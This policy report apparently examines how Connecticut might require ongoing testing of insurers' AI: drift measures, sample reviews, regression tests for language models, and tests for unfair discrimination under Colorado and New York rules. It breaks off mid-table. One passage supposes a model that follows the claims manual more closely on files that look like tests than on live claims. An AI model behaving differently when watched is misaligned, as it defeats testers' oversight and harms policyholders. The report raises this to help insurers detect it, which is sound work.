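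Model drift is decay in a model's performance caused by changes in the data, and it has two main forms. The cases can change, as when owners of older houses start applying, or the same kinds of cases can start to have different outcomes, which researchers call concept drift. For example, if plumbers double their prices, a burst pipe in the same house costs more than the model predicts. An insurer needs to watch for both forms, because a test for one can easily miss the other. Hilton (2026) reported in April, in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, that a speaker at an NAIC discussion called drift "a major concern" and wanted companies to give details of how they test for it.

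### Validation, monitoring, retesting and audit

Federal bank regulators have published guidance on the risks of models since 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in 2026. It does not cover insurers, but it separates several activities that the phrase "ongoing testing" combines.

Validation tests whether a model does its job and where its limits are, and a bank generally does it before first using the model. Monitoring checks whether a model in use still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Internal auditors examine whether the people responsible for these checks did them rigorously, and generally don't repeat their work. Retesting means running the validation tests again, on new cases or on a new version of the model, though the guidance doesn't treat it as a separate activity.

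A home insurer that monitors its model might find that the share of applicants with high risk scores has risen since spring. Retesting the model would show whether those scores are still accurate. An auditor would ask whether anyone looked at the spring figures and what they did next. A company can pass the audit with a poor model if it followed its procedures, and it can monitor a model for years without learning whether the model's answers are right.

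Connecticut's proposal could require monitoring, retesting or both. If a dashboard of monthly averages is enough to comply, many insurers already do.

In the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 60 of 84 large insurers said they document drift in their models, 69 said they document accuracy, and 59 said they audit the models. More than a quarter did not report documenting drift. The states running the survey had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance, so insurers had less reason than usual to exaggerate.

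Insurers' descriptions of their testing vary a great deal. One insurer tests its own models for drift, retrains them about every six months, as needed, and works with vendors to make sure they do the same. Another audits "as needed". A third produces a daily report on how often employees correct the software's entries, and retrains the model when its accuracy falls below a set level. However, this company counts every uncorrected entry as right, so its reported accuracy would rise to 100% if employees stopped checking.

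### Comparing predictions with later outcomes

The most direct test of a predictive model is to wait and count. Bank regulators call this outcomes analysis.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses and its model gives them an average 4% chance of a claim within a year, which predicts 40 claims. At the end of the year, the insurer compares the actual number of claims with the prediction. It can also make this comparison within each band of predicted risk, since a model can be right on average and still lead the insurer to overcharge owners of safe houses and undercharge owners of risky ones.

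Chance limits what an insurer can learn by comparing predicted claims with actual claims. If a model correctly predicts that each of 1,000 houses has a 4% risk of a claim in a year, the number of claims will still fall between about 28 and 52 in 19 years out of 20. If the true risk rises to 5%, the insurer should expect 50 claims, which is within that range, so it would miss this 25% rise more often than not. An insurer with 100,000 similar houses would easily notice the same rise, so large insurers can learn much more from their own outcomes than small ones can. A bad storm can also distort the comparison because it damages many neighboring houses at once.

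### Reviewing a random sample

For many claims decisions, no later event shows whether the software was right, so experts have to judge the case again. Guideline 3.4 of Bulletin MC-25 already suggests this as one method.

The insurer should choose the files at random, since a supervisor who picks them may favor tidy ones. The reviewer should decide each case before seeing the software's answer, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Giving some files to two reviewers also helps. If two experienced adjusters disagree on 5% of claims, a 5% disagreement between an adjuster and the software isn't much evidence against the software.

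Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. If the software were wrong on 1% of claims, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The insurer can so say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at roughly 3 divided by n when a sample of n cases contains no errors.

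A 1% error limit still allows 1,000 errors in 100,000 claims, and those errors could fall mostly on one kind of customer or loss. If the insurer handles 2,000 burst-pipe claims a year and its software gets half of them wrong, those claims alone produce 1,000 errors, but a sample of 300 claims would include only about six for burst pipes. To find such problems, the insurer has to draw extra files from the types of claims where an error would be most harmful or most likely.

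A clean sample is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors. If they catch only half of them, the upper limit on the error rate doubles to about 2%. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% requires a much larger clean sample, of about 3,000.

The result applies only to the system that made those decisions. An insurer that reviews 25 claims a month will have reviewed 300 by the end of December, but if the vendor replaced the model at the end of June, the current version decided only 150 of them. With no errors in those 150, the limit is 2%.

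### Measuring changes in the cases

Comparing current applicants or claims with those in the training data is a quicker check than waiting for outcomes or expert reviews. Lenders have done this for years with credit scores, which resemble underwriting scores, most often using the population stability index (PSI).

The calculation sorts cases into bands, such as low, middle and high risk. For each band, q is the band's share of cases in the training data and P is its share now. The index is

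PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P ÷ q)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. If no band's share has changed, the index is zero. The rule of thumb that du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe treats anything below 0.1 as no substantial change, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and higher values as a substantial one.

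Here is an example with three bands of applicants:

| Risk band | Share at training (q) | Share now (P) | P − q | ln(P ÷ q) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

The index is 0.063, well below the customary alarm level, even though the top band has grown by half. If the insurer refuses everyone in that band, it now turns away 3,000 of every 10,000 applicants, up from 2,000. If the middle band stayed the same, the top band would have to reach almost 33% of applicants before the index passed 0.1.

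The fixed thresholds also don't account for how many cases the insurer has. With 100 applications in these three bands, chance alone would raise the index above 0.06 about one time in twenty, so a reading of 0.063 would be little evidence of a real change. With 10,000 applications, chance would rarely raise it above 0.001, so the same reading would be overwhelming evidence of one.

Replacing the thresholds with a standard statistical test creates the opposite problem, because the test can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model built on 100,000 customers, half of them men. If men make up 50.5% of a later group of the same size, a common test finds a statistically significant change, although few people would rebuild a model over half a percentage point.

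They also discuss a simpler measure, the largest relative change in any band. In the example above, it is 50%, because the top band grew by half. The company sets its own alarm level, with a lower one for models that could do more damage. This would suit insurance well, because a band that leads to refusals deserves more attention than one that changes a premium by $10. But tiny bands set off the alarm too easily. A band that grows from 1% of applicants to 1.5% also scores 50%.

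An alarm from any of these measures doesn't show that the model is wrong. If a new data supplier starts reporting small past claims that the old one left out, every applicant will look riskier even though the applicants are the same. The model can also be wrong without setting off an alarm, which is more dangerous. If plumbers double their prices, the mix of houses doesn't change and the index stays at zero, but the model underestimates the cost of every burst pipe. Two changes can also cancel each other out. If applicants' houses get older while their claims records improve, the average score may hardly move, so the insurer should measure each input as well as the final score.

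Naveed and colleagues found that only two of their 94 sources monitored concept drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) explains that the most direct methods compare predictions with true outcomes. Companies often don't have those outcomes yet, which is likely one reason concept drift is rarely monitored.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A lender that predicts defaults over 12 months has to wait 12 months to check its predictions. A home insurer also waits at least a year, and a life insurer may wait decades. The company may have replaced the model twice before it can check the predictions.

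One way to fill the gap is to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to each of 1,000 answers, about 900 should be correct, and if its average confidence drops to 80%, its accuracy has probably dropped too. *FMMO* (2026) identifies the main weakness of this method, which is that it relies on the model's own scores without checking the true answers, so it would miss a model that became less accurate but stayed just as confident. The paper proposes also checking the inputs and which factors drive the model's answers, and calling for an audit if any of the three measures indicates a problem. This should catch more problems than confidence alone, but it would also produce more false alarms.

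An insurer can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have made a claim, because that person never became its customer. If the model wrongly refuses careful owners of old houses, the company won't be able to detect the mistake from its claims records. Worse, when the company retrains the model on its own customers, those owners will be missing from the new data.

The insurer could accept a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse and then follow their claims. This gives the strongest evidence, but it costs money, and the insurer may be reluctant to explain to its regulator why it accepts some customers at random. A cheaper option is for underwriters to review a sample of refusals without seeing the model's scores. Their judgment is weaker evidence than a claims record, particularly if the model was trained on their own past decisions.

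Fraud scores have a similar gap. Investigators look mainly at claims with high scores, so they can find out how many of those are honest, but they learn almost nothing about fraud among claims with low scores. Investigating a few randomly chosen low-scoring claims would show how much fraud the scores miss, though it would also delay payment to some honest people.

Denials that nobody appeals are easier to check, because the insurer still has the file. Suppose an insurer denies 20,000 claims a year and asks independent reviewers to examine 300 of them, chosen at random whether or not the customer appealed. If the reviewers would overturn 30, the true rate of wrongful denial is probably between 7% and 14%, or 1,400 to 2,800 denials a year. Even this wide range is far more informative than the reversal rate on appeals, which was all the plaintiffs had in the nH Predict case. A random review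 of denials would probably do policyholders more good for its cost than any other test in this section.

### Language models and agents

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the bank guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". State insurance regulators are also at an early stage. NAIC materials from August 2026 record a discussion of how expectations might change as companies move from predictive AI to generative AI and AI agents.

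Many insurers will use another company's language models, which that company can change at any time. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers do not always publish what they changed when they update hosted models. In its example, which appears to be hypothetical, a travel assistant is instructed to recommend non-stop flights first but occasionally ignores the instruction after an unannounced update. No error appears, and the company finds out weeks later from falling customer satisfaction. Similarly, an insurer's model that used to cite the policy clause in every denial letter might start leaving it out of one letter in thirty.

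The paper recommends regression testing, which means repeating the same tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. An insurer could collect 200 past claims, have experts agree on the right answer to each, and run them all through the model every night. According to the paper, these tests must run continuously, because a company that tests only when it releases its own updates will miss changes its vendor makes in between.

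Someone has to look at the claims where the answer changed, because the old and new versions of a system can get the same total score while making different mistakes. If both versions get 190 of 200 claims right, the new one may have fixed ten old mistakes and made ten new ones, perhaps all on claims involving children.

An insurer should also avoid changing the model and the prompt, the written instructions the model works from, at the same time. *AI Assurance* treats this as the riskiest kind of update. If the score falls, the company can't tell which change caused it. It is safer to test the new model with the old prompt, then the old model with the new prompt, and finally the new model with the new prompt.

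A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. After the insurer caps water damage coverage at $10,000, some of the agreed answers will be wrong. If developers keep adjusting the prompt until it passes on the same 200 claims, the prompt will suit those claims better than others. The insurer should keep some test cases hidden from the developers and regularly replace part of the set.

Language models also usually choose words with some randomness, so they can give different answers on the same claim. Suppose a model handles a certain claim correctly nine times in ten. Testing it once has only a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while testing it ten times has about a 65% chance. Even when the model's average accuracy is good, two customers with identical claims have a fair complaint if one gets paid and the other doesn't.

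An agent's small error rates add up over many steps. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step claim without a mistake only about 90% of the time. Naveed and colleagues warn that monitoring only the last response can also conceal partly finished tasks, needless actions or "a correct answer reached through an unsafe action". An agent might pay the New Haven family exactly what the insurer owes them, but do so before it has received the plumber's invoice. A tester who compares only the payments would mark that claim as correct. To catch the mistake, the tester needs a record of every step, and a copy of the payment system in which the agent can make mistakes without sending anyone money.

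A model may behave differently when it is being tested. Test files often look artificial, with round numbers, tidy documents and placeholder names, and a language model can respond to these cues. It might follow the claims manual closely on a file that looks like a test and less closely on a real one. An insurer can reduce this risk by building its tests from real claims without tidying them up. It can also compare the model's score on the test set with experts' blind review of its live decisions. If the model gets 97% of test claims right but only 90% of comparable live ones, the insurer should rely on the lower figure, whatever the reason for the gap.

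Many companies sell software for this kind of monitoring, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, and most of those were industry sources such as vendors' websites. Another 24 reported tests on stored data or in other controlled conditions, and only nine tested monitoring in a live system. Evidence is scarcest for generative AI. Many of the newer tools use one language model to grade another, which is cheap enough to do for every claim, but the grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Before relying on such a tool, an insurer should check the grader against its own experts' decisions on a few hundred claims.

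### How often to test, and who can afford it

A rule could require tests at fixed intervals, such as once a year, or after certain events, such as an update to the model.

Testing at fixed intervals is easy to enforce, since an examiner only has to ask for the latest report. It also catches slow changes that nobody noticed, including adjusters who gradually stop checking. But a yearly test can leave a new problem undetected for months. If an insurer that decides 100,000 claims a year tests its software every January, and an update on 1 February raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, the software will make about 1,800 extra wrong decisions before the next test.

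Testing after specific events puts the effort where the risk is. Sensible triggers would include a new model version or prompt, a change in policy terms, a new group of customers, and an alarm from one of the drift measures. The bank guidance leans toward this approach. It sets no calendar and ties the frequency of validation to factors such as a model's purpose and how often and how much it changes. But somebody has to notice the event, and an insurer can't retest after an update it never heard about. Learning about updates may become easier. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported in August 2026 that a proposed NAIC framework for outside data and models could require vendors to supply change logs, while insurers would stay responsible for testing and monitoring.

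Retesting both after every known change and on a schedule is better than doing either alone. An insurer could set the maximum time between tests at perhaps three months for software that denies medical claims and a year for software that sorts mail. For language models hosted by a vendor, a small automatic test every night would catch many unannounced updates within a day.

Testing is proportionally more expensive for small insurers. Automatic tests cost little to run once built, but expert review takes staff time. At half an hour a file, reviewing 300 claims takes 150 hours, or about a month of one adjuster's time. This is trivial for a company that handles 100,000 claims a year. A company with 2,000 claims would still have to review about 280 of them, or one in seven, to establish the same 1% limit, because a sample's precision depends mostly on its own size and very little on the total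 number of claims.

Small insurers may not have the staff for ongoing testing. Cole and colleagues report that even among the larger companies in the NAIC surveys, "lack of resources and expertise" was a common reason for not using AI. A costly testing rule could discourage small insurers from using AI at all, or lead them to choose whichever vendor offers a ready-made compliance report.

The usual reply is that testing should be proportionate, a principle Bulletin MC-25 already accepts in guideline 1.4. The bank regulators go further and direct their guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Connecticut could similarly let a small insurer review 60 claims instead of 280. Finding no errors in those 60 would put the error rate below about 5%, or at most about 100 errors in 2,000 claims. By comparison, a large insurer with 100,000 claims could make 1,000 errors under a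 1% limit.

That argument works for the state as a whole but less well for the customer. A family has weaker protection if its insurer has shown only that it gets fewer than one claim in twenty wrong, rather than fewer than one in a hundred, and a wrongly denied operation is just as serious at a small company. It would be fairer to reduce testing for low-stakes uses at every company and keep the same standard for denials at all of them. Small insurers that use the same vendor's model in the same way could pool their reviews to share the cost, although each would still have to check how its own employees use the model.

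## Testing for unfair discrimination

An accuracy test reveals unequal treatment only if someone breaks down the results by group. Even then, many differences between groups are lawful, so the insurer has to work out which ones are unlawful.

### What insurance law counts as unfair

Connecticut's rating laws mainly forbid charging different prices for the same risk. For business policies, the Connecticut General Statutes let a rating plan reflect "any differences among risks that can be demonstrated to have a probable effect" on losses or expenses. For individual health policies, *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 38a-488* prohibits discrimination "between individuals of the same class."

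The Department applied this idea in December 2015, when it banned price optimization, the practice of setting a premium partly by how likely the customer is to shop around. Insurance Journal's *Connecticut Bans Use of Price Optimization in Insurance Rates* (2015) reported that two policyholders with the same loss history and risk profile could get different increases. Katharine Wade, then the commissioner, called this "a discriminatory practice", although it had nothing to do with race or sex.

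Connecticut also restricts or forbids treating people differently on certain grounds. Under the Connecticut General Statutes, an insurer may charge a person with a physical disability more only if sound actuarial principles or experience support the difference. It may not charge someone more for having been exposed before birth to diethylstilbestrol, a drug doctors once prescribed in pregnancy, even though exposure raises the risk of some cancers. The legislature chose to spread the cost of that risk over other policyholders.

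An unequal outcome is a difference between groups in average price, approvals or payments, whatever its cause. Suppose an insurer charges more for old roofs, and Black homeowners in its area have older roofs on average. They will pay more on average, even though owners with the same roof pay the same price. That gap alone doesn't violate Connecticut's rating standard, but other laws may require the insurer to justify it. The homeowners suing State Farm rely on one such law, the federal Fair Housing Act.

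Proxy discrimination occurs when a variable stands in for membership of a protected group. In this invented example, an insurer scores 2,000 drivers without knowing which group they belong to:

| Drivers | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 200 drivers, 10% make a claim | 800 drivers, 10% make a claim |
| Group B | 800 drivers, 20% make a claim | 200 drivers, 20% make a claim |
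| Both groups | 18% make a claim | 12% make a claim |

The insurer sees that drivers with low scores make 50% more claims and charges them 50% more. But within each group, the score does not predict claims. It only helps the insurer guess who is in group B, and those guesses are poor. As a result, a low-scoring driver in group A pays more than a high-scoring driver in group B, even though the driver in group B is twice as likely to make a claim.

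Real variables are seldom such pure proxies. The law firm Debevoise, in *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024), distinguishes a broad and a narrow definition of "proxy". Under the broad definition, any input that correlates with a protected group is a proxy. Under the narrow one, which the firm prefers, an input is a proxy only if it draws its predictive power largely from that correlation. The narrow definition is more workable, since almost anything about a person's home or finances correlates with race in the United States. But it would exclude a variable that draws, say, a third of its predictive power from that correlation.

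### Credit scores, ZIP codes and fraud flags

Car and home insurers have long used credit history to predict claims. Connecticut limits this use in personal insurance but doesn't ban it.

The Federal Trade Commission tested whether such scores are proxies for race and ethnicity in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), using car insurance policies from five companies. Adding the scores to a model of risk raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%, and lowered that of white customers by 1.6%. When the commission estimated the scores' effect again while controlling for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, the increases fell to 8.9% and 3.5%. The scores' role as a proxy therefore accounted for about a tenth of the increase for Black customers and about a sixth of the increase for Hispanic customers.

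By these figures, credit scores mostly produce an unequal outcome and only partly work as a proxy. The evidence is old, though, and one commissioner dissented over the use of data supplied by the industry. The study also measured risk by what insurers paid out, so if adjusters underpaid some groups' claims, those groups would look less risky than they were.

A ZIP code provides information about risk, such as the distance to the coast, the number of break-ins and what local plumbers charge. It also provides information about race, because many neighborhoods are segregated. Redlining means refusing to insure people, or giving them worse terms, because of where they live. *Commissioner to adopt regulations prohibiting redlining*, another section of Connecticut's statutes, calls for rules listing the practices that count as unfair discrimination.

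An insurer could check its use of ZIP codes by adding the direct causes of losses to its model. If distance to a fire station, flood height and repair costs explain the whole difference between two neighborhoods, the insurer can drop the ZIP code without losing accuracy. If a difference remains and follows the neighborhoods' racial makeup, the insurer needs to explain it.

A fraud flag is harder to fit into these laws because it doesn't set a rate. Connecticut's law on claims prohibits failing to act "with reasonable promptness" and refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation, but only when an insurer does either often enough to indicate a general business practice. Those provisions don't require any comparison between groups, so an insurer could investigate every flagged claim within a reasonable time and still put Black families through twice as many investigations as white families.

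Models that flag claims for fraud are also trained on past investigations. If investigators used to look hardest at claims from certain neighborhoods, they found most of their fraud there, and a model trained on their files will keep flagging claims from those neighborhoods.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

To compare racial groups, an insurer needs to know people's race, but it seldom does, partly because regulators once worked to keep race out of insurance. New York, for example, banned questions about race on insurance forms in 1964. Statisticians therefore estimate race, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

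Take an applicant who, to keep the arithmetic short, must be either Black or white.

1. The insurer looks up the surname in census tables. Suppose 40% of people with this surname are Black and 60% are white.
2. It looks up the neighborhood. Suppose 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans live there, and 2 in every 100,000 white Americans.
3. It multiplies. The weight for Black is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and for white it is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
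4. It divides each weight by the total of 3.6. The applicant has a 67% chance of being Black.
5. For BIFSG, it also multiplies by how common the first name is in each group. If the name is twice as common among white people, the weights become equal and the estimate drops to 50%.

The method assumes that, within each racial group, names have nothing to do with neighborhoods. This is only roughly true.

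*Using the Census Bureau's surname list to improve estimates of race/ethnicity and associated disparities* (Elliott et al., 2009) compared BISG's estimates with the self-reported race of almost two million health plan members. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. When a person in a racial group was compared with a person outside it, BISG gave the person in the group the higher probability of belonging to it about 93% of the time. It did poorly for Native Americans and people of more than one race.

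That is good enough for comparing large groups but not for labeling individuals. The estimates work best as weights, so that the applicant above counts as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. If the insurer assigns each person to their most likely group, it ignores the uncertainty in the estimates.

Mislabeling usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose an insurer approves 80% of one group and 68% of another, but a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other. The measured rates will be 77.6% and 70.4%, so a 12-point gap will look like a gap of about 7 points.

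The method can also overstate the gap if an insurer charges more in mostly Black neighborhoods. It will count many of the white people who live there as Black, so estimated race will follow the neighborhood more closely than actual race does. An insurer that has real data on even a small sample of volunteers should use it to check whether its estimates make the gap look too large or too small.

### Approving 80% of one group and 68% of another

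Assume now that the insurer knows everyone's group. It approves 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 680 of 1,000 from group B.

The simplest measure divides the lower approval rate by the higher, which gives 0.85. The insurer therefore passes the four-fifths rule that federal employment regulators have used since 1978, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring.

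Counting refusals gives a different impression. The insurer turned down 320 people in group B, 60% more than the 200 it turned down in group A. The 0.85 and the 60% describe the same decisions, and a company that may choose its own measure will probably report the 0.85.

A significance test asks whether chance could explain the gap. Overall, the insurer approved 74% of applicants. If that were the true rate for both groups, the difference between two samples of 1,000 would typically vary by

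√(0.74 × 0.26 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0196

or about 2 points. Dividing the 12-point gap by this gives a z-score of about 6.1. Statisticians usually treat anything above 1.96 as significant, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

With 50 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the typical variation rises to 8.8 points and z falls to about 1.4, so the gap is not statistically significant. The insurer would need a little over 100 applicants in each group for a 12-point gap to be significant. A small insurer can therefore pass a significance test year after year because it has too few applicants, even if its treatment of the two groups is just as unequal.

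A clear gap in approval rates still isn't proof of unfair discrimination. Suppose the insurer approves 90% of houses with newer roofs and 50% of houses with old ones, whichever group the owner is in. If 75% of group A and 45% of group B have newer roofs, the approval rates are 80% and 68%, and roof age explains the whole gap. The insurer would then have to show that old roofs lead to enough claims to justify the refusals, and that it judges roof age from aerial photographs equally well in both groups' neighborhoods.

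### Colorado's law and its missing test

Colorado's law goes furthest. *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), the section of state statute enacted by SB 21-169, prohibits unfair discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. It covers marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management, reimbursement and claims, so it can apply to a fraud flag.

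Under the statute, unfair discrimination requires that an insurer use external consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or a model built on such data. The data or model must correlate with a protected characteristic, and its use must lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group with that characteristic. The outcome must also be worse than "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs, would justify. The law therefore permits differences in outcomes that risk explains but prohibits anything beyond that, regardless of intent.

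Testing can produce evidence against the company that does it, which gives insurers a reason not to test. Colorado addresses this by keeping the documents insurers submit confidential and out of private lawsuits, and by allowing a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model. Confidentiality also prevents customers from seeing the results, unless the commissioner publishes them in aggregate.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets out how insurers must govern these models. It has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since 15 October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their models, monitor them for drift and report each year on their compliance with the regulation. An officer must attest that the insurer complies or submit a plan to correct any failure. When a health insurer uses such a model to help decide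 whether to deny or modify a request for care, a health care provider must have final responsibility for the decision. Insurers must also describe the tests for unfair discrimination that they ran under the state's testing rules.

Colorado still has no testing rules five years after its law passed, although insurers there must have a system for acting on test results. The Division published draft rules for life insurers in September 2023 but never adopted them. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the Division has waived the requirement for life, car and health insurers to describe their testing until it adopts testing rules. The Division reissued that waiver on 10 June 2026.

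The draft is still worth studying because it specifies its tests exactly. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a life insurer would estimate every applicant's race with BIFSG. It would then compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants, adjusting for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. If a difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate further. A similar test for premiums had a 5% threshold.

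The minimum size sensibly excludes trivial gaps, but errors in estimating race can make a large gap look small enough to exclude. If 30% of the people in each estimated group belonged to the other, a true gap of 12 points would be measured as 4.8, and the insurer could stop testing there.

In the next stage, the insurer would build two models of its own approvals, one with estimated race and one without, and compare the weight that each piece of external data carries. The draft would treat data as unfairly discriminatory for "any" difference in its weight. This is a worse problem than the previous stage's, because weights nearly always shift a little when a statistician adds a related variable. Credit scores in the Federal Trade Commission's study would presumably have failed, although about nine-tenths of their effect on Black customers remained after the controls.

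The draft also leaves out losses. It uses medical history and other traditional factors as a stand-in for risk, without comparing how many people in each group died or what their policies cost the insurer. The statute's definition depends on that comparison. As Colorado began work on a test for car insurance, the American Academy of Actuaries wrote in *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025) that regulators can't find unfair discrimination by "analyzing premium independent from losses." It also warned that insurers were unlikely to hold estimates of race and might hesitate to share them.

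Colorado may drop the draft's method. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) notes that the Division had shown renewed interest in testing, but it was unclear whether the Division would still prescribe measures such as BIFSG. The firm objects that BIFSG introduces "a significant error rate."

### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024, and the state was still using its own guidance in May 2026. Like Bulletin MC-25, the letter interprets existing law and creates no new duty. It covers every type of insurance but applies only to underwriting and pricing.

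The letter's test has three steps, which Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, describe:

1. The insurer checks whether its AI or external data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, or on customers who are otherwise similar. If it finds none, it can stop.
2. If it finds one, it looks for a legitimate and lawful reason. Without a reason, it must change the system and start again.
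3. If it has a reason, it searches for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. If one exists, the insurer should switch to it. If none exists, it repeats the search at least once a year.

The insurer should test before launch, at least annually afterward, and whenever it makes a material change. In the approval example, the 12-point gap would probably take the insurer to the second step, where it could cite the roofs as the reason for the gap. It would then have to look for a better criterion than roof age alone, such as an inspection that lets owners of sound old roofs qualify.

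New York sets no threshold for the first step, so an insurer that wanted to stop there could pick a lenient one. It also leaves the choice of statistics to insurers, though it encourages them to use several. The statistics it lists include the approval ratio, the odds of denial and the z-score. It mentions BISG without endorsing it, and doesn't expect insurers to collect new data from customers.

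Insurers must also explain in words why a variable should affect risk. Gene Benger, a former lawyer for the New York regulator, gave an example in Bloomberg Law's *New York Takes ‘Gingerly’ Approach Regulating Insurers’ AI Risks* (2024), while the letter was still a draft. A model might find that it rains on days when a certain person eats ice cream, but an insurer couldn't use ice cream to predict rain without some logical link. This check would catch absurd variables but is weaker against plausible ones, because a clever analyst can think of a reason why almost any shopping habit reveals carelessness.

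### Where Connecticut differs

| Point | Colorado | New York | Connecticut, under Bulletin MC-25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Statute and regulation | Guidance | Guidance |
| Business covered | Marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management, reimbursement and claims | Underwriting and pricing | The whole insurance life cycle |
| Systems covered | Models that use external consumer data | AI systems and external data | AI systems |
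| Test for unfair discrimination | None adopted; detailed draft from 2023 | Three steps, at least once a year | Method left to the insurer |
| Numerical threshold | Only in the draft | None | None |
| Search for a less discriminatory method | Not required | At least once a year while a justified gap remains | Not mentioned |

Connecticut's guidance has the widest scope and the least detail. It would cover a language model that reads only the claim file, which Colorado's regulation might miss because the model uses no external consumer data. It also covers fraud flags, which New York's letter leaves out. But an insurer in Connecticut can meet the bulletin's expectations without estimating anyone's race, comparing approval rates or looking for a less discriminatory alternative.

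If the "ongoing testing" in the December proposal includes the legal tests that Hershman described in July, the Department could use New York's three steps and add a minimum standard for the first. For example, it could require insurers to report both the approval ratio and the z-score for every group with at least 100 applicants. Colorado's experience suggests that the Department should not try to settle the entire method in one rule.

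### Should equal risk mean equal price?

Much of the disagreement about these tests comes from a disagreement about fairness. Most actuaries start from an argument like this:

1. A premium pays for the expected cost of a customer's claims, plus expenses.
2. Two customers with the same expected cost put the same burden on everyone else the company insures.
3. If they pay different premiums, one of them is covering part of the other's cost.
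4. An insurer shouldn't make one customer cover another's cost.

People with equal risk should therefore pay equal prices, and people with higher risk should pay more, whatever group they belong to.

The second premise is questionable because a person doesn't have a single expected cost that the insurer can look up. A model that uses the age of a house's roof might estimate a 4% chance of a claim, while one that also uses the owner's credit score might estimate 6%. Two models can also be equally accurate overall and still rank the same customers differently. In that case, the actuary can't justify choosing one over the other by replying that insurers should use the most accurate model they have.

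The fourth premise conflicts with laws that most people accept. Connecticut makes other policyholders pay for the extra risk of people exposed to diethylstilbestrol, and it forbids insurers to charge victims of domestic violence more. A defender of the argument would say that legislatures may make such exceptions openly, but companies shouldn't make their own. That seems right, but the defender then concedes that the public can override the default of equal price for equal risk.

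Insurers also have a practical reason to charge by risk. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it $600 a year each and half cost it $900, and it charges everyone $750. A rival can offer the cheaper half $650. They leave, and the insurer has to raise its price to $900 for those who remain. This is a serious problem for one company acting alone, but much less so if the state imposes the same rule on every insurer and people have to buy the coverage, as drivers generally do.

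The argument that outcomes across groups matter in themselves runs differently:

1. People need insurance to drive legally or get a mortgage, so a refusal or a high price costs them more than the policy.
2. Some of the difference in measured risk between racial groups comes from past discrimination, for example over who could buy a house and where.
3. An insurer that charges for this difference adds to the earlier harm, even if it means no harm itself.
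4. Insurers can often narrow the gap without losing much accuracy.

On this view, insurers should measure outcomes by group and choose the method that narrows the gap when the cost is small.

Critics usually dispute the third premise. They argue that the insurer didn't cause the earlier harm, and that if it charges some customers less than they cost to insure, others will pay the difference, including poor families in groups the policy wasn't meant to help. They would rather the state paid for subsidies with taxes. This is a strong objection to requiring equal average premiums, but a weak one when an insurer has two models of nearly equal accuracy and would refuse far fewer Black applicants by using one of them.

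There is little evidence on whether insurers often have that choice. In 2007, the Federal Trade Commission tried and failed to build a credit score that predicted claims as well with smaller differences between groups. Insurers today have far more data and better methods, so that failure shouldn't discourage them from trying. New York's third step would make each company find out for its own models, which makes it the most useful idea in any of these rules.

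### Why a fraud flag can't be fair by every measure

People who agree that groups deserve equal treatment still have to choose what to make equal. An insurer that uses AI to flag fraud might want a flagged claim to be equally likely to be fraudulent in each group, which is a form of calibration. It might also want equal error rates, so that honest customers in each group have the same chance of being flagged, and dishonest ones the same chance of being caught. If the groups have different rates of fraud, no imperfect flag can meet all three conditions.

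Suppose each group files 1,000 claims, and 100 are fraudulent in group A and 50 in group B. The flag catches 80% of the fraud in both groups, and half of all flagged claims are fraudulent.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 50 |
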